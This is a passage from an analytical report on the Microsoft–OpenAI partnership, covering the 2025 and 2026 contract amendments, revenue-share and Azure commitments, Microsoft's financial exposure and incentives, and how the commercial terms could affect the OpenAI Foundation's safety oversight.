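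Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to computing thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. In the same deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period.

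### The April 2026 amendment

The exclusive terms lasted about six months. In February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon's cloud division would be the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's chips. Quartz (2026) cited earlier reports that Microsoft had considered suing both companies. The dispute was presumably about whether Frontier was an API product, because API products had to stay on Azure. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company, Microsoft never took legal action.

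Instead, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced an amended agreement on April 27. The table compares it with the October terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API on Azure only until AGI, with some exceptions; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
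| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 regardless of technical progress, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Not mentioned | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to research | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Panel to verify AGI | Required | Not mentioned |
| Additional Azure purchases | $250 billion | Not mentioned |

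Microsoft lost its exclusivity and accepted a limit on what OpenAI would pay it. In return, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and an AGI declaration could no longer cut off the payments it received. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reported that Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly. This suggests that investors thought Microsoft had given up more than it gained, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

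OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The companies did not disclose the cap on total payments, but Particle News, a news aggregator, put it at $38 billion. If that is right and the cap counts only payments at the 20% rate, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue and could stop paying before 2030.

The April deal amends the October one, so the terms it doesn't mention probably still apply. There is some independent evidence that the $250 billion commitment does. Microsoft's contracted commercial revenue rose from $627 billion at the end of March to $678 billion at the end of June. Canceling most of the OpenAI contract would have lowered it sharply unless Microsoft had signed equally large contracts elsewhere. The published figures can't be used to check the AGI panel or the research licence in the same way.

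### Revenue, receivables and contracted sales

The $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI was about 7% of Microsoft's $331.8 billion total for fiscal year 2026, and about twice the $11.9 billion that Microsoft had paid into OpenAI since 2019. The second comparison makes the investment look better than it is, because Microsoft has to build and run data centers to earn much of that revenue.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue has since grown to about 11%, or $10 billion, in the quarter to September 30, 2026. Bishop noted that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices.

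Microsoft includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments in these figures but doesn't separate them from cloud sales. The split matters because the payments cost Microsoft almost nothing to earn, while cloud sales require chips and electricity. But the payments have a cap and an end date. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, has said a higher proportion of service revenue would make him more positive about Microsoft's AI services, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

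OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on June 30, 2026, about three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the year's average rate. Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days, but OpenAI was not necessarily paying late. Its purchases were growing, so the balance would have been less than three months of recent revenue, and some of it may be revenue-share payments that the October agreement let OpenAI spread out.

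Microsoft publishes the revenue and receivable figures because it accounts for its OpenAI stake under the equity method. That makes OpenAI a related party under ASC 850, the US standard on related parties, so Microsoft must disclose its transactions with OpenAI. Readers can then judge how much of Microsoft's business comes from a company it partly owns. If Microsoft lost significant influence over OpenAI, this requirement would probably no longer apply. But US rules also require companies to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of annual revenue, and OpenAI would meet that test if it stayed at 11%.

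The contracted sales are much larger. Microsoft reports them as its commercial remaining performance obligation, the revenue that business customers have committed to but Microsoft has not yet recognized. This was $625 billion on December 31, 2025, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it, or roughly $281 billion.

By September 30, 2026, the total was $677 billion, up 73% in a year, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. That growth rate implies about $391 billion in September 2025, so most of the increase came in the single quarter when OpenAI made its $250 billion commitment. Microsoft did not say what percentage of the later totals came from OpenAI. If OpenAI's part were still $281 billion, it would be about 42% of the $677 billion.

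At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take more than six years to spend $250 billion on Azure, and longer once the revenue share is taken out. The contract's value depends on OpenAI's ability to pay, and OpenAI has been losing billions of dollars a quarter.

### What Microsoft gains when OpenAI grows

Microsoft benefits as a shareholder when OpenAI becomes more valuable, especially when OpenAI sells new shares at a high price. Suppose OpenAI needs $50 billion. If investors value the company at $450 billion before investing, they receive 10% of it, and Microsoft's 25% falls to 22.5%. At $950 billion, they receive only 5%, and Microsoft keeps 23.75%. A higher price also produces a larger dilution gain in Microsoft's accounts. At the $852 billion valuation that Particle News reported for an early 2026 funding round, 25% of OpenAI would be worth $213 billion.

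As a supplier, Microsoft benefits when OpenAI buys its computing, which can conflict with its interest as a shareholder. In a simplified example, OpenAI pays Microsoft $100 for computing that costs $60 to provide. Microsoft earns $40, but OpenAI's net assets fall by $100, so a 25% claim on them falls by $25. Microsoft is $15 better off even if OpenAI gets nothing useful from the computing. If the computing cost $80 to provide, Microsoft would be $5 worse off.

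Microsoft's claim under hypothetical liquidation at book value (HLBV) may not change in proportion to its percentage stake. Microsoft's gross margin on its whole cloud business was 66% in fiscal year 2026, but it doesn't publish its margin on sales to OpenAI. It is therefore only an inference that Microsoft would gain from OpenAI spending that the company's other owners would consider wasteful.

The revenue share creates a similar conflict because it depends on sales rather than profit. If OpenAI sells a $100 subscription that costs $90 to provide and pays Microsoft $20, OpenAI loses $10. Microsoft receives $20 but loses $2.50 on its stake. This conflict would end once OpenAI's payments reached the cap. Microsoft would then gain from extra sales mainly through its shares and Azure.

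### Dependence on one customer

OpenAI may provide as much as 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Nadella said that Microsoft's AI business was bringing in more than $37 billion at an annual rate in the March 2026 quarter, up 123% in a year. From this, Lu (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, estimated AI revenue of about $34 billion for the full fiscal year. Steady growth at that pace gives roughly the same figure, and the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 71% of it. The estimated share could be wrong, because Microsoft may not count all of its OpenAI revenue as AI revenue.

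Corden (2026) used the same estimate in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* and called the concentration "rather unhealthy". Microsoft would still have large fixed costs to cover if OpenAI bought less than it promised. As of June 30, 2026, Microsoft had committed $443.5 billion to leases for data centers and offices, and $194.1 billion to purchases, primarily for data centers. Microsoft warns in its annual report that partners who are also major Azure customers may change their plans, and that the expected demand may never arrive.

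This dependence probably makes Microsoft more patient about collecting what OpenAI owes and more cautious about suing it. Suing over the Amazon deal, for example, would have meant suing the customer behind almost half of Microsoft's contracted sales. The dependence also gives Microsoft a reason to help OpenAI raise money, since OpenAI can use that money to pay its Azure bills.

Meanwhile, Microsoft has been making its products less dependent on OpenAI's technology. It has invested in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, and in June 2026 it released seven models of its own under the name MAI. On its June-quarter earnings call, Microsoft said its Maia 200 chip was running both OpenAI and MAI models. But these steps don't replace OpenAI as a buyer of computing.

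### What an AGI declaration would change

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI had a strong financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had equally strong reasons to resist a declaration. Once verified, a declaration would have ended the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's research. A panel had to verify any declaration, which took the final decision away from both companies, though the panel's independence would have depended on how they chose its members.

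The April amendment removed most of the financial consequences of an AGI declaration. The revenue share now runs through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI achieves, and Microsoft's exclusive rights have already ended. If the remaining October terms still apply, a declaration would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods, but that access expires after 2030 anyway.

An AGI declaration might even benefit Microsoft. The computing thresholds apply to models it builds with OpenAI's intellectual property before AGI is declared, so a literal reading suggests that a declaration would lift them. This inference rests on one sentence in the October announcement, and the contract may say otherwise.

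Microsoft also has a reason to want OpenAI's models to improve, because its licence lets it use them in its own products through 2032. On its earnings call for the March 2026 quarter, Microsoft described building on OpenAI's intellectual property to lower the cost of its services, including parts of its Copilot assistant. Microsoft no longer shares its own revenue with OpenAI, so it keeps more of what it earns from OpenAI's models. But rival cloud providers can now sell those models too, which may reduce the prices Microsoft can charge.

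### Whether the accounting gain affects decisions

The $7.6 billion gain itself probably has little influence on Microsoft's decisions. It brought in no cash, and Microsoft excludes OpenAI's effect from its adjusted earnings and from the forecasts it gives investors. Microsoft says the adjusted figures help investors understand its performance.

Excluding OpenAI from Microsoft's adjusted profit may matter more than the gain does. When OpenAI buys computing from Microsoft, adjusted profit includes Microsoft's profit on the sale but not its share of the resulting loss at OpenAI. In the example above, the $100 purchase would add $40 to adjusted profit before tax, although Microsoft would be only $15 better off.

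Executive pay seems to work in the same way. According to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, financial targets determined 70% of Nadella's annual cash incentive for fiscal year 2025 and 50% of the other top executives'. The two measures were revenue and operating income, which Microsoft adjusts for the plan.

Gains and losses on the OpenAI stake appear below operating income, so they would not normally affect either measure. OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft count toward both, unless the plan's adjustments remove them. The 2025 statement covers the year before the gain, but if Microsoft used the same measures for fiscal year 2026, the $10.0 billion pre-tax gain would not have raised the part of the cash incentives tied to financial targets.

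Cash is a small part of Nadella's pay, however. Stock awards made up 83% of his target pay for fiscal year 2025, and the amount he received depended on several performance measures. One adjustment to the payout was based on how Microsoft's total shareholder return (share price gains plus dividends) compared with that of other S&P 500 companies. OpenAI can affect his pay through Microsoft's share price, but the accounting gain could have done so only if investors had overlooked the published adjustments.

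### Microsoft's influence and the Foundation's oversight

Microsoft has much more commercial influence over OpenAI than formal control, because the OpenAI Foundation chooses the board. Neither the October nor the April announcement mentions a board seat for Microsoft or a replacement for its old veto over "Major Decisions". In its annual report, Microsoft warns that it has "limited ability to control or influence" companies in arrangements like this one. For example, Microsoft objected to OpenAI's deal with Amazon, then gave up the exclusivity it might have sued to protect.

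Microsoft's stake probably allows it to sue to enforce the OpenAI directors' duty to weigh the company's public purpose, since Delaware law gives that right to shareholders who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation. But Microsoft would have little financial reason to sue over a decision that increased OpenAI's sales.

Elon Musk, the most prominent critic of the relationship, filed a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose and Microsoft of helping it do so. Musk owns a competing AI business, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. In their announcements, the companies wrote about advancing AI responsibly and spreading its benefits, but they did not discuss how the commercial terms might affect the Foundation's oversight.

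The terms could make it harder for the OpenAI Foundation to oversee safety. If the Foundation's directors delayed a model for safety reasons, OpenAI would lose sales while still owing Microsoft for the computing it had contracted to buy. Microsoft would lose revenue-share payments and perhaps some Azure sales. None of the published terms rewards Microsoft for a delay, and the companies have not explained who decides which safety guardrails are "appropriate" for models developed after AGI.

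Releasing a dangerous model could also hurt Microsoft, because a serious accident could reduce the value of its OpenAI stake and damage its own products, many of which use OpenAI's technology. But that loss is uncertain and could be years away, whereas delaying a release would reduce revenue within a quarter or two. The likely result is some pressure toward faster releases. This is an inference from the terms, and the companies' announcements and filings contain no example of Microsoft pressing OpenAI to release a model against the Foundation's wishes.
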